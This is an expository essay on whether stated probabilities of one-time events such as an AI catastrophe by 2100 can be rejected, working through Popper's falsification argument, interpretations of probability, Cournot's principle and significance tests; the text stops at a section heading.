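# Rules for rejecting stated probabilities of one-time catastrophes, including AI catastrophe

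## What a probability claim about one event says, and why no observation contradicts it

People assign probabilities to events that recur, such as a coin landing heads, and to events that can happen at most once. "This coin is fair" means that heads has a probability of one half on every toss. "There is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100" gives the probability of a single event, in which artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a disaster from which humanity never recovers. Researchers, company heads and forecasters have stated many such probabilities, informally called P(doom).

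The philosopher Karl Popper showed in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (published in German in 1934 and in English in 1959) that no observation can contradict a claim like the one about the coin. His argument also applies to the catastrophe. He proposed that scientists should still reject some probability claims by convention. Such a convention is a rejection rule, in which people decide in advance which outcomes will lead them to treat a claim as false, although logic does not require it. The significance tests that statisticians run on experimental data are also rejection rules. These rules suit coins and gas molecules because anyone can produce more of them. Whether a rejection rule can apply to a catastrophe that would happen only once depends first on what a person who states "10%" is claiming.

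### Falsification and basic statements

Popper proposed falsifiability as the way to distinguish science from everything else. A theory is scientific if some possible observation would contradict it. He relied on an asymmetry between proof and refutation, since one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white but no number of white swans proves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses the example of the conservation of energy, which amounts to "there is no perpetual motion machine". A true report of a perpetual motion machine at a particular place and time would refute the law.

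Popper called a report of the form "there is an X at Y" a basic statement. The X must be observable, so that other people can check the report. He added that these can only be observers suitably placed in space and time, but said he would not elaborate, which leaves unclear how the requirement applies to a catastrophe without survivors.

Scientists accept basic statements by agreement, much as a jury agrees on a verdict, and can later reconsider them. Even the refutation of "all swans are white" therefore depends partly on convention, because somebody has to decide that the bird really was a swan and really was black. Once scientists accept that, the refutation follows logically. With a probability claim, they can agree on every observation and still be unable to deduce whether the claim is true or false.

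### Twenty heads in a row

Popper's argument, in section 65 of the book, needs only the binomial formula. If a coin has probability p of landing heads and the tosses are independent, the probability of exactly k heads in n tosses is

n! / (k! (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

If p is strictly between 0 and 1, every factor in that product is positive, so the product is positive for every k and n. The formula therefore doesn't make any result impossible, however lopsided.

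If a coin is fair, the probability that twenty tosses all land heads is (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. Most people watching such a run would stop believing the coin was fair well before the twentieth toss. But a fair coin can land heads twenty times in a row, and we should expect such runs if the tossing goes on long enough. In a million batches of twenty tosses, the probability that at least one batch is all heads is about 61%.

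Requiring the strange result to repeat does not help either. Suppose the next twenty tosses are also heads. Popper replies that two deviant runs in succession are one longer deviant run, here of forty heads, with a probability of about one in a trillion. That probability is still above zero, as is the probability of four hundred heads. Only an infinite sequence, which nobody observes, could contradict the claim.

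Verification fails for the same reason, since no finite record can establish that the proportion of heads is one half and always will be. "This coin is fair" does imply open-ended predictions, for instance that after any toss, another tail will eventually come. An observer can see this prediction come true many times but can never see it fail, because the next tail may always come later.

Popper saw at once how bad this was for him. Physics is full of probability hypotheses: physicists explain the steady pressure of a gas as the summed effect of a vast number of random molecular collisions, and quantum theory yields probabilities throughout. If falsifiability marks off science, and nobody can falsify a probability hypothesis, then much of the best physics of his day fell on the wrong side of the line, in the company of the psychoanalytic theories he had meant to exclude. He conceded that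 this looked fatal to his ideas on method. Yet physicists do discard probability hypotheses, and seem to know when to do it. He concluded that they were adding a decision of their own to the logic, a decision to treat some very improbable things as forbidden, and that his job was to find out with what right they did so and where they drew the line. (His answer was to reject a probability only for a deviation that people can reproduce.)

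The claim that AI catastrophe has a 10% probability by 2100 concerns a single event. It gives catastrophe a probability of 0.1 and its absence 0.9. Neither is zero, so neither outcome would contradict the claim. The same is true of one-off probabilities for past events. In May 2011, three days after announcing that American troops had killed Osama bin Laden in a compound, Barack Obama told an interviewer that it had been "a 55/45 situation" whether bin Laden was there at all. In *On Individual Risk* (2018), which collects this case and several like it, the statistician Philip Dawid asks whether the outcome in any sense justified the 55. Logically, bin Laden's absence would have been just as compatible with that number.

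The outcome of one event can contradict a stated probability only if that probability is zero or one. Someone who gives the catastrophe a probability of zero, meaning that it will not happen, is proved wrong if it happens, whereas a probability of 0.001% is compatible with either outcome.

### Three readings of a one-off probability

The argument so far treats probability as a number that obeys certain rules of calculation. Almost nobody disputes those rules, but people disagree about what the number refers to. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant. As Dawid retells it, some people in Berlin and New York thought that three meteorologists in ten expected rain, and a young woman in Athens said that if we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of them. Meteorologists mean that on three out of ten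 days like today, at least a trace of rain falls the next day. The choice of reading matters here because it determines what claim a rejection rule would reject.

On the frequency reading, a probability is the proportion of cases in which something happens over a long series. Richard von Mises, whose theory Popper reworked in the 1930s, defined it as the limit of that proportion as the series grows without end. A single throw of a die then has no probability of its own. People who say that the next throw has a one-in-six chance of showing five are applying the proportion for a whole class of throws to one of them. Popper allowed this way of speaking but saw a problem with it. A man's probability of dying within a given period depends on whether one counts him with his age group or with his occupation, and there is no general rule for choosing the right class.

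A rule that works under this reading therefore rejects a statement about a class. That is what we want for the coin, but for the AI claim somebody has to choose the class. One forecaster might count past technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, and another might count species that met a more capable competitor, many of which died out. A rule could reject a figure for either class without addressing how this century will go. The remaining option is to imagine this century repeated many times, with catastrophe in a tenth of the runs. Dawid considers this approach for the Earth's weather and finds it "closer to science fiction than to real science", since we can observe only the run we are in.

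Some critics think the frequency reading fails even for coins. In *Probabilities Are Single-Case, or Nothing*, the physicist D. M. Appleby imagines a coin that lands heads half the time for an unimaginably long first stretch of its history, and a quarter of the time forever after. On von Mises's definition, its probability of heads is one quarter, but the figure that matters to anyone who will ever toss it is one half. A frequentist will object that coins are unlikely to behave like that, but this objection assumes that the probability stays the same from toss to toss, and so that each toss has a probability. Appleby concludes that anyone who reasons from frequencies is already using single-case probabilities.

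Because of quantum theory, Popper came to want single-case probabilities too, and in the 1950s he replaced the frequency reading with a propensity reading. A propensity is a physical tendency of a situation to produce an outcome, as real as a force and present even if the situation arises only once. This seems the natural reading of "10% by 2100" for anyone who thinks the number describes the world. The number would then be a claim about how strongly present conditions tend toward disaster, and a rule that rejected the number would be rejecting that claim.

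Under Popper's propensity theory, the claim that a coin is fair is false if its propensity to land heads on the first toss is not one half. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, objects that nobody can describe a measurement that would reveal the propensity of that toss, so the claim cannot be falsified even if it is false. He thinks Popper should have classed his own theory as metaphysical. Rosenthal (2006), in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, traces the problem to a circularity. We know other dispositions by their effects. Sugar, for example, is soluble, so it dissolves when we put it in water. Similarly, a die with a propensity of one in six to land on six should do so in about a sixth of throws. But this happens only *with high probability*, and probability is what the theory was supposed to explain.

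The philosopher Donald Gillies tried to make propensities testable by experiment by tying them to long runs of repetitions. Mauricio Suárez, in *A critique of empiricist propensity theories*, considers this the most accomplished theory of its type but objects that it equates propensities with probabilities. Even if Gillies is right, his theory is of little use here because, like the frequency reading, it gives no probability to an event that can't be repeated.

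On the third reading, a probability measures how strongly one person believes something, usually by the odds at which that person would bet. Someone whose probability of catastrophe by 2100 is 10% should be about equally willing to buy or sell, for $10, a ticket that pays $100 if it happens. A ticket on human extinction would be worthless to its holder, so testing that belief would need a different contract. On this reading, single events pose no difficulty and no probability is unknown, since a person who had to bet would come up with a figure.

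Personal probabilities are also easy to test, in a way. Dawid points out that if "this coin is fair" merely describes someone's beliefs, one can check it without tossing the coin, by watching how she gambles. If she gives three to one on heads, the description is false. This test rejects a claim about her psychology, and the result would be the same whether the coin was fair or bent. Applied to P(doom), the test would show whether a forecaster who says 10% behaves like someone who believes 10%. That is worth knowing, but people don't ask for P(doom) to learn about the forecaster.

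A second check needs no observation. Personal probabilities have to be coherent, meaning they must not commit their owner to a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Suppose someone puts 15% on a catastrophe by 2050 and 10% on one by 2100. She would pay $15 for a ticket that pays $100 if a catastrophe happens by 2050, and she would sell the same kind of ticket for 2100 for $10. Any catastrophe by 2050 is also one by 2100, so she must pay out whatever she collects, and she loses at least $5 in every case. She has to change at least one of the figures, but coherence does not determine which. Someone who says 10% for both dates, or 90% for both, passes this check.

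Bruno de Finetti, who did most to develop the personal reading of probability, proved a theorem connecting belief to frequency. If a person's beliefs about a series of tosses don't depend on the order of the results, she must be certain that the proportion of heads will settle down to some limit. Dawid warns that her certainty doesn't guarantee that the limit exists. The theorem also requires a series, so it doesn't apply to a one-time event.

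Many people who publish a probability of AI catastrophe, such as 10%, would say that it is the *reasonable* degree of belief given the evidence, and few would accept that they are only reporting their state of mind. Appleby defends a reading of this sort. In his example, Alice buys one ticket in a lottery with a million tickets and wins, although she could not reasonably have expected to. Similarly, a catastrophe in 2060 would not show that 10% had been an unreasonable figure in 2026. Under this reading, a rule that rejects a stated probability rejects a judgment about evidence, and people can at least argue about the quality of the evidence before the event.

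### Deadlines and models

The form of a stated probability determines whether there will ever be an outcome to which a rule could apply.

When a probability has a deadline, as in "a 10% chance of human extinction by 2100", we can know after that date whether the event happened. If people are alive on 1 January 2101, the basic statement that they are alive will contradict the prediction "humanity will be extinct by 2100". It will not contradict a stated probability of 10%, or even 99%, but a rule for rejecting probabilities could still use that outcome.

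If someone says "there is a 10% chance that AI will destroy us" without giving a deadline, only the catastrophe itself could settle whether it will happen. Survival can't, because the catastrophe could still come later. Anyone who gives this number must also think that the annual risk will fall, but hasn't said when. A constant risk of 0.14% a year adds up to about 10% over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 and about 51% over 500 years, and it approaches certainty over unlimited time.

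A probability claim can easily lose its deadline when people repeat it. Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid believes the figure came from the website of a testing company, Myriad Genetics, which gave the risk for people with mutations like hers as "up to 87%" by age 70. If so, the age limit was dropped, and the upper limit for a group was reported as one woman's risk.

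The other form is a probability that someone computes from a model, with or without a deadline for the event. Suppose an analyst gives a 50% chance that machines more capable than people arrive by 2100, a 40% chance that, if they do, their aims will clash with ours, and a 50% chance that we then fail to contain them. Multiplying these gives 10%, which is the probability of all three if the model is right. No observation can contradict the multiplication, so a rule for rejecting the result has to address the assumptions.

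It is often unclear what those assumptions describe in the world. Dawid gives the example of a statistical weather model that includes a correlation between the temperatures in Greenwich and New York at noon on one day in 2020. Each temperature occurs only once, so there is no set of pairs from which to calculate the correlation, and he doubts that it corresponds to anything outside the model. The analyst's 40% has the same problem unless it also implies something about events that people can observe earlier or more than once.

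## Popper's rule: reject a probability only for a reproducible deviation

Popper first showed that, without a rule, people could explain even gravity as chance. Suppose someone claims that there is no law of gravity and that particles move at random. There is then an extremely small but nonzero probability that all the particles in a region will, for a while, move exactly as the law of gravity requires. We can therefore calculate how long the world would have to last for such a period to become almost certain. Anyone who assumes that the world does last that long can then say that we happen to live in one of those periods.

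The same trick works with twenty heads in a row, or any other event whose probability is above zero, because the event becomes nearly certain if we can make the series as long as we like. Popper objected that people could "explain" every regularity in this way, and he called such explanations speculative metaphysics. He had assumed everyone would see how useless they were, but in a later note he admitted that they were more tempting than he had imagined. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane, for example, had argued from the statistical theory of entropy that the world is almost certain to wind itself up again by accident if we wait long enough.

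Someone who had put the probability of AI catastrophe at one in a million could use the same trick after it happened, by saying that in a universe with enough civilisations it was bound to happen to one of them.

### How small is negligible?

Popper's remedy, in section 68 of the book, is to decide "never to explain physical effects, i.e. reproducible regularities, as accumulations of accidents". An effect is reproducible if anyone can produce it again by setting up the stated conditions. Under this rule, observers who find a reproducible deviation from what a probability hypothesis leads them to expect must reject the hypothesis rather than attribute the deviation to luck.

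They still need to know how large a departure counts. Popper's own example is the pressure of a gas, but a coin will do. His argument uses three quantities:

- *n*, the number of events, such as tosses;
- the permitted interval around the claimed probability p, within which the observed proportion has to fall;
- ε (epsilon), the probability that the proportion falls outside the interval even though the claim is true. This is the probability that scientists agree to neglect.

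Any two of these determine the third. The choice of ε seems arbitrary, and Popper imagines asking a physicist whether he would neglect 0.001 or 0.000001. The physicist replies that ε doesn't interest him. He has chosen n instead and made it so large that the choice of ε hardly matters.

For large n, the permitted interval extends about z × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of p, where z is 3.29 if ε is 0.001 and 4.89 if ε is 0.000001. Making ε a thousand times smaller therefore widens the interval by only about half. For a fair coin, the number of heads permitted is:

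| Tosses | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 ± about 1,650 | 500,000 ± about 2,450 |
| 100 | 34 to 66 | 26 to 74 |
| 20 | 3 to 17 | 0 to 20 |

With a million tosses, the permitted proportion of heads is 0.5 ± 0.0016 under the larger ε and 0.5 ± 0.0024 under the smaller. With twenty tosses, the choice of ε matters a great deal, because the smaller ε permits every possible result, including twenty heads.

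Even a million tosses can leave a dispute, because 502,000 heads is outside one interval and inside the other. More tosses can resolve it. If the coin lands heads 50.2% of the time, a hundred million tosses will give about 50.2 million heads. The two intervals will have shrunk to ±0.00016 and ±0.00024, and both exclude that result. In a gas, where n might be 10^20, the intervals differ by less than one part in a billion, which no pressure gauge can detect. Popper calls n large when even changing the order of magnitude of ε moves the edge of the interval by no more than the imprecision of the measurement. The precision of the instruments then determines where the line falls, as it does for any other physical law, so the line is not arbitrary.

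### With one event, everything depends on ε

Popper's rule doesn't work for a single event, because the proportion of catastrophes is either 0 or 1 and there is no interval to narrow by collecting more events. A stated probability of 10% rules out a catastrophe for someone who neglects probabilities of 0.1 or less, but not for someone who neglects only probabilities of 0.001 or less.

Suppose an expert says that the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is one in ten thousand, and the catastrophe happens. We would reject the claim if ε were 0.001 and keep it if ε were 0.000001. The people who disagreed about 502,000 heads could settle the matter with more tosses, but we can't rerun the years up to 2100. The verdict depends entirely on whether the stated probability is smaller than ε, so it depends on the arbitrary choice that Popper's physicist avoided. Statisticians do fix such a threshold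 in advance, but for a single event they can't defend it with Popper's argument that its exact value makes no difference.

Popper's rule would not reject the expert's claim even if everyone agreed on ε, because it also requires the deviation to be reproducible. Popper added this requirement to answer the objection that even the most improbable things will happen some day. For example, all the molecules of a gas could, by chance, withdraw into one half of their container. For just 100 molecules and a chosen half, the probability at any moment is about one in 10^30. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had written that some things never happen because they are too improbable, but Popper avoided this claim because nobody could test it. He says only that such an occurrence would not be a physical *effect*, because nobody could bring it about again. A physicist who happened to see it could not show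 it to a colleague, and could never be sure that he had not made a mistake.

The rule therefore permits atypical runs, even repeated ones, because we should expect them in any long chance sequence. It forbids systematic deviations that people can predict and reproduce, such as a supposedly fair coin landing heads about 50.2% of the time in every batch of ten million tosses.

Popper's rule is consistent with his proof that no observation contradicts a probability claim. Logically, two deviant runs in succession are still just one longer deviant run, as he argued in that proof. Treating a repeated deviation as a refutation is a convention. People have a reason to adopt it because the repetition supplies a rival claim, such as "this coin lands heads 50.2% of the time", which anyone who doubts it can test.

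### What counts as reproducible

Popper applied the same requirement to science as a whole. In section 22 he holds that a few stray observations that contradict a theory are not enough to overthrow it, because irreproducible single occurrences have no significance for science. He says scientists should treat a theory as falsified only when they have found a reproducible effect that refutes it, described that effect in a low-level hypothesis, and tested that hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that one genuine counter-instance is enough to falsify a theory in Popper's logic but never enough in his method.

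Popper had in mind the recent work of the physicist Dayton Miller at Mount Wilson in California. Between 1921 and 1926, Miller obtained a positive result in the Michelson experiment, which tests for the Earth's motion through the ether. Others, and Miller himself, had earlier found negative results. Later experimenters also got negative results, and physicists attributed Miller's to some unknown source of error. When Popper wrote, nobody had explained Miller's result in detail, but physicists had not revised their theories to fit it.

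The biologist J. H. Woodger asked Popper how many times people have to reproduce an effect. Popper replied that in some cases they don't have to reproduce it even once, because he requires only that other people could test the report. For example, someone might refute "all ravens are black" by reporting a family of white ravens in the New York zoo. If a visitor goes to check and learns that the birds have died, he can still question witnesses and read documents, and decide whether to accept the report.

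A catastrophe that left survivors would easily meet that standard. If AI systems destroyed most of civilisation in 2060, survivors could inspect the ruins and records for decades. Popper's worry that an observer might be mistaken therefore doesn't justify ignoring such a catastrophe, though it does justify ignoring one physicist's glimpse of a strange gas.

Establishing that white ravens existed is enough to reject "all ravens are black", because they contradict it. A catastrophe is compatible with "there was a 10% chance of a catastrophe", so establishing that it happened doesn't show a deviation in Popper's sense. To show one, observers would have to find that catastrophes happen more than one time in ten whenever the same conditions recur, which they can't do because nobody can repeat this century.

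As written, then, Popper's rule never rejects a stated probability because a single catastrophe happened or failed to happen. Whatever happens, it would reject neither a 99% probability of catastrophe by 2100 nor a 10% one. This is hard to accept for extreme probabilities. If an expert put the probability at one in 10^30 and the catastrophe came the following year, almost everyone would conclude that the expert had been wrong. The rule still would not reject the expert's estimate, because no one could reproduce the event.

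In 1934, Popper held that probability statements are metaphysical and have no empirical significance unless people use them as falsifiable statements. He accepted talk of the probability of a single event as long as people understood it as an "indefinite prediction", by which we admit that we know nothing definite about the event beyond the class to which it belongs. We can test only the claim about frequencies in that class. He also thought that seeing the result of a throw of a die doesn't change its probability. As one of the throws of a fair die, a throw has a one in six probability of showing five both before and after it lands. Learning the result only lets us put the throw into a different class, that of throws that showed five. By this reasoning, a catastrophe in 2060 would not change a 10% probability assigned to it relative to its class.

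### Popper's later notes on large samples

When the book appeared in English in 1959, Popper said in a note that a new appendix clarified and superseded part of this argument. The appendix contains a measure of how strongly a piece of evidence e supports a hypothesis h:

E = [P(e given h) − P(e)] / [P(e given h) + P(e)].

Here P(e given h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(e) is its probability without the hypothesis. Popper calculates P(e) by treating every possible number of heads as equally likely. E is close to 1 when the hypothesis makes an otherwise improbable result very probable, and close to −1 when it makes the result far less probable.

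On this measure, a million tosses support the claim that a coin is fair only if the number of heads is within about 1,830 of half a million. That range covers less than 0.4% of the possible counts, and every other count is evidence against the claim. If the coin gave 505,000 heads, E would be almost −1. Popper concludes that we can decide to treat a strongly negative E in a large sample as a refutation. He even thought we could expect to refute a false probability hypothesis more confidently than an ordinary false hypothesis, because almost every large sample would count against it.

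This version of the rule requires a large sample, with no mention of a second one. The change makes little difference for coins, since a million tosses already contain a great deal of repetition. The rule still cannot refute a probability stated for a single event, because Popper restricts the decision to large n. The formula does give a value when n is 1. There are then two possible outcomes, so each has a P(e) of one half, and the 10% claim gets an E of (0.1 − 0.5)/(0.1 + 0.5), or −0.67, after a catastrophe and 0.29 after survival. Besides falling outside Popper's restriction, these values depend on treating catastrophe and survival as equally likely to begin with, which few people would accept. In a large sample, that starting assumption hardly matters.

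Popper needed the restriction to reproducible deviations, because a rule that rejected any hypothesis making the evidence very improbable would always reject the hypothesis that a coin is fair. Every particular record of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in 10^301, whether it is all heads or an ordinary mixture. Popper therefore requires the evidence to be a statistical summary, such as the number of heads. In 1972 he added another note, which calls a falsifying rule published by Donald Gillies the year before a most important contribution. Gillies's rule is close to the significance tests that statisticians use.

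### Propensities and a single event

Popper's 1934 verdict on single events depended on his frequency interpretation of probability, which he later gave up for the propensity interpretation. In *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1983), largely written by 1956, Popper says that events that repeat too rarely to yield a frequency may still have a propensity. On that interpretation, a forecast such as "10% by 2100" can be true or false even if nobody ever finds out which.

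To test probabilities, however, Popper goes back to frequencies. Mathematicians had proved that in an infinite sequence of independent events with the same propensity, the proportion of successes settles at that propensity with a probability of exactly one. He preferred this to older theorems that gave only probabilities close to one, because improbable things do happen, such as winning a lottery, whereas a ticket with zero probability of winning never wins. He called the result a bridge from propensities to observable proportions, although he conceded that nobody can produce an infinite sequence. A long finite sequence can approximate one, but an event that occurs once can't.

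Popper's example of a loaded die shows how much the tests depend on repetition. The die has a movable weight inside, and shifting the weight away from the face marked 1 increases the propensity to throw a 1. We can't calculate by how much, because it also depends on whether the die lands on steel, velvet or mud, but we can find out by throwing the die many times with the weight in each position. Someone who thinks that a new treaty has lowered the propensity for an AI catastrophe is making the same sort of claim, but can't test it with repeated trials.

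Dawid questions which number the propensity of a single toss should be. Suppose half the coins from a mint land heads 40% of the time and the other half 60%, and we draw a coin and toss it once. If we draw a 60% coin, its propensity to land heads seems to be 0.6. But if we think of the toss as one of many first tosses of newly drawn coins, the propensity seems to be 0.5. A real physical quantity can have only one value, and we could not determine which value is right with any instrument.

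A Popperian would answer that these are two experiments. Popper makes the same distinction for a die, between the probability of a 2 among all throws and its probability among the throws that come up even. Dawid replies that the conditions of a toss don't change just because we think of it as part of a different series. The Popperian has a good response as long as the mint can supply coins, since anyone can run both experiments, by tossing one coin repeatedly or by tossing a new coin each time. Nobody can run the corresponding experiments for the years up to 2100, so people could disagree for ever about whether the relevant situation is "a civilisation that builds advanced AI" or "this civilisation, with its present laboratories and laws".

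Popper anticipated Dawid's later charge that propensities are metaphysical, and his answer is the best defence of the theory. He argues that propensities are no more metaphysical than Newton's forces, which the philosopher George Berkeley denounced as occult. We observe only the acceleration a force produces, and likewise only the frequencies that propensities produce. He adds that almost everything we say goes beyond observation. For example, "Here is a glass of water" implies a great deal about how the liquid would behave in circumstances that nobody has tried.

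This is a good defence of propensities in general, but the analogy fails for a single event. If we know a body's mass, we can see the force on it in its acceleration on that one occasion, and twice the force produces twice the acceleration. Propensities of 10% and 20% can each result only in a catastrophe or no catastrophe on one occasion. Popper adds, with quantum theory as his example, that even the part of a propensity claim that goes beyond frequencies is in a sense testable. But he means testable by frequency statements of a different kind, which also require many events.

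A mathematical result in Dawid's paper makes the point more exactly. Suppose one theory gives a coin a probability of 0.5 of landing heads on every toss, and another gives it 0.9 on the first toss and 0.5 on all the others. Any pattern in an infinite series of tosses that has a probability of zero on one theory also has a probability of zero on the other. A test that rejects a theory only when such a pattern occurs will therefore reject both theories or neither. Such a test can reject a complete theory, but it can never single out one of the theory's probabilities for rejection unless that probability is zero or one.

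Dawid accepts that the word "metaphysical" is open to some argument. He thinks claims about propensities are untestable in principle, but says he could understand someone who thought that better theories or instruments might one day make them testable. Popper would probably have accepted the label. In his notes to the 1959 edition he called the propensity reading a conjecture about the structure of the world, and said he had come to see that people can rationally argue about and criticise some metaphysical doctrines that no observation could refute. In that spirit, someone who doubts that present conditions have a 10% tendency towards AI catastrophe can ask which conditions the tendency depends on and why it isn't 1% or 50%. People can argue about those reasons before 2100, and the outcome will not settle the argument.

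## Significance tests and other rules that act on one improbable outcome

Popper would not reject a probability claim because of one improbable event unless other people could reproduce the deviation. Other philosophers and mathematicians have been willing to reject a claim after a single improbable event. Some of their rules are older than Popper's, and one, the significance test, is standard in most experimental sciences. Because improbable things happen all the time, each rule needs some way to avoid rejecting correct probability claims.

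### Cournot's principle

The simplest rule is to assume that an event singled out in advance will not happen if its probability is very small. Maurice Fréchet named this Cournot's principle in 1949, but *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency* (Shafer, 2006) traces it to Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi* of 1713. Bernoulli proved that in a long enough series of independent trials, the frequency of an event is very probably close to its probability. To draw a conclusion about an actual series, he treated a very high probability as "moral certainty".

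In 1843 the French mathematician and economist Augustin Cournot argued that a heavy cone balancing on its tip is mathematically possible but physically impossible, because its probability is vanishingly small. He thought that probability theory connects to the world only by ruling out such events. If he was right, a probability hypothesis makes a factual claim only where it gives an event a probability close to zero or one, and the hypothesis is wrong if an event it rules out happens. Shafer says that mathematicians who accepted this needed no further principle to justify rejecting a hypothesis.

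They did need to decide which probabilities were small enough. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon treated 9,999 in 10,000 as moral certainty. The mathematician Émile Borel, who later called the principle "the only law of chance", suggested neglecting probabilities of 10^−6 on the human scale, 10^−15 on the terrestrial scale and 10^−50 on the cosmic scale. Twenty heads in a row has a probability just below his human threshold, and it takes fifty to get below the terrestrial one. It isn't obvious whether the human or the terrestrial threshold applies to human extinction, and the two differ by a factor of a billion.

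Fréchet distinguished two forms of the principle. In the strong form, a very improbable event will not happen on the particular trial we have in mind. In the weak form, which he preferred, such an event happens only rarely over many repeated trials. Only the strong form applies to a one-time event. Shafer points out that people who measure probabilities by frequencies also need the strong form. When we estimate a coin's probability of heads from one long series of tosses, we assume that this series isn't one of the rare misleading ones.

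Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 book, which set out the standard axioms of probability, includes two pages on how the theory applies to the world. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, describes the two principles in those pages. Principle A is that we can be practically certain that over many repetitions an event's frequency will differ only slightly from its probability. Principle B is that if the probability is very small, we can be practically certain that the event will not occur "on a single realization" of the conditions. This is the strong form, but Kolmogorov assumed that people could repeat the conditions without limit. Applying Principle B to the years up to 2100 requires dropping that assumption.

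Vovk adds that both principles implicitly require us to choose the event before the experiment. Kolmogorov warned that we can be practically certain of each of a great many statements without being practically certain that they are all true. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, we can be practically certain that any given ticket will lose, but one of them will win.

Shafer and Vovk have restated the principle in terms of betting, which makes the need to choose in advance easier to see. Suppose a bettor can buy any bet at the price the hypothesis implies and never risks more than she has. If the hypothesis is right, she is unlikely to multiply her money by a large factor. Someone who doubts that a coin is fair can bet $1 on twenty heads in a row and collect $1,048,576 if they come up. Her winnings then measure the evidence against the hypothesis that the coin is fair. She wins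 nothing if she waits for the result and then says she would have bet on that sequence.

The English logician John Venn called it a common mistake to assume that a very unlikely event will not happen. He was logically right, so Cournot's principle can be defended only as a convention, and people who adopt it will occasionally reject a true hypothesis.

### Fisher's disjunction and the Neyman–Pearson test

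British statisticians treated hypothesis testing separately from the question of what probability means. Ronald Fisher, the most influential of them, discussed the Pleiades, a tight cluster of stars. In 1767 the astronomer John Michell had calculated that so close a group would almost never form if the stars were scattered at random. Fisher thought this left two possibilities: "either an exceptionally rare chance has occurred", or the theory of random distribution is not true. This is Fisher's disjunction, and it applies to a single outcome, such as this arrangement of stars, which nobody could repeat.

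To run a significance test, a statistician chooses a summary of the data, such as the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, and calculates the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis were true. For example, if a coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses and the hypothesis is that the coin is fair, the probability of eight or more heads is 56/1,024, or about 5.5%. The smaller this probability, the stronger the case against the hypothesis. Fisher's method doesn't require the statistician to say what other hypothesis might be true.

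In Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's theory, the statistician must state a rival hypothesis, such as "this coin lands heads 80% of the time", and fix in advance which results will lead to rejection. She can then make two kinds of error. She may reject the original hypothesis when it is true, or keep it when the rival is true. The significance level is the probability of making the first error if the original hypothesis is true, and the power of the test is the probability of avoiding the second if the rival is true.

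The philosopher Deborah Mayo (1992) gives the example of the rule "reject if at least 80% of the tosses are heads". With ten tosses, this rule rejects a fair coin about 5.5% of the time (its significance level) and detects a coin that lands heads 80% of the time about 68% of the time (its power). With twenty tosses and a threshold of fourteen heads, the significance level is 5.8% and the power is 91%. Among rules with the same significance level, Neyman and Pearson recommended the one with the greatest power. When both hypotheses specify exact probabilities, that rule rejects the hypothesis for the outcomes whose probability under the rival is highest relative to their probability under the hypothesis.

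### Why a low probability is not enough

A rule that rejects any hypothesis giving the observed outcome a very low probability can reject a true hypothesis, because every detailed record of many coin tosses is improbable. Popper therefore required a statistical summary of the tosses, but a summary can also be improbable. Gillies, in developing his falsifying rule, imagined a million tosses that give exactly 500,000 heads. This is the most probable number of heads for a fair coin, yet its probability is only about 0.0008. A rule that neglected probabilities below 0.001 would therefore reject the fair coin whatever number of heads came up.

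Gillies's solution was to compare the probability of the observed outcome with that of the most probable one. Exactly 500,000 heads is the most probable outcome, so it isn't evidence that the coin is unfair. Getting 502,000 heads is about 3,000 times less probable, so it might be.

This comparison isn't enough by itself either. Imagine a machine that draws the number 0 with a probability of 1% and each of 9,900 other numbers with a probability of 0.01%. Each of those numbers is a hundred times less probable than 0, but the machine draws one of them 99% of the time. So, in outline, the outcomes that lead to rejection must each be much less probable than the most probable outcome, and together they must have a small probability. The 502,000 heads meet both conditions, the second because a fair coin misses half a million by 2,000 or more only about once in 16,000 series.

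Neyman had already found a difficulty for rules like this, which philosophers call Neyman's paradox. It arises when a quantity varies continuously, because the rule then has to compare probability densities, such as the probability per hour. Suppose a hypothesis implies that parcels travelling 100 km take between 1 and 100 hours, and that any two ranges of times whose endpoints have the same ratio are equally probable, so a parcel is as likely to take 1 to 10 hours as 10 to 100. The density per hour is then a hundred times greater near 1 hour than near 100. A parcel that takes 90 hours is among the slowest 5%, where the density is lowest, so the rule rejects the hypothesis. But if we record speeds instead, which run from 1 to 100 km/h, the density is highest at the slow end. The rule then doesn't reject the hypothesis for the 90-hour parcel, which travelled at 1.1 km/h, but would reject it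 for a parcel that arrived in 1.1 hours.

Redhead (1974), in *On Neyman's Paradox and the Theory of Statistical Tests*, gave the strongest version of the problem, in which competing conventions can give conflicting verdicts on every sample. One possible reply is that real measurements have limited precision. If a clock records the time to the nearest minute, converting each reading into a speed doesn't change its probability, so the ranking of the readings by probability stays the same. But then the verdict can depend on whether we used a clock or a speedometer. Philosophers have not agreed on an answer.

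Neyman and Pearson avoid the paradox by comparing two hypotheses. When we switch from hours to kilometres per hour, the density of the parcel's result changes by the same factor under both hypotheses, so the ratio of the two densities stays the same. This is a strong argument for requiring a rival hypothesis. Gillies nevertheless argued that we should give up the Neyman–Pearson theory, because its results sometimes contradict those of his rule.

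Gillies's own example can be turned into such a case. Suppose the rival to the hypothesis of a million honest tosses of a fair coin is that somebody faked the record to come out exactly even. The rival gives 500,000 heads a probability of one, about 1,250 times the probability under the honest hypothesis. A Neyman–Pearson test would therefore reject the honest hypothesis on the result that Gillies's rule treats as the best possible fit. Fisher raised a similar suspicion in 1936, when he argued that Gregor Mendel's counts of pea plants agreed with Mendel's theory more closely than chance would lead us to expect. It seems right to be suspicious of such a result, but the reason is that we can think of someone who might have wanted it.

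### There is no probabilistic modus tollens

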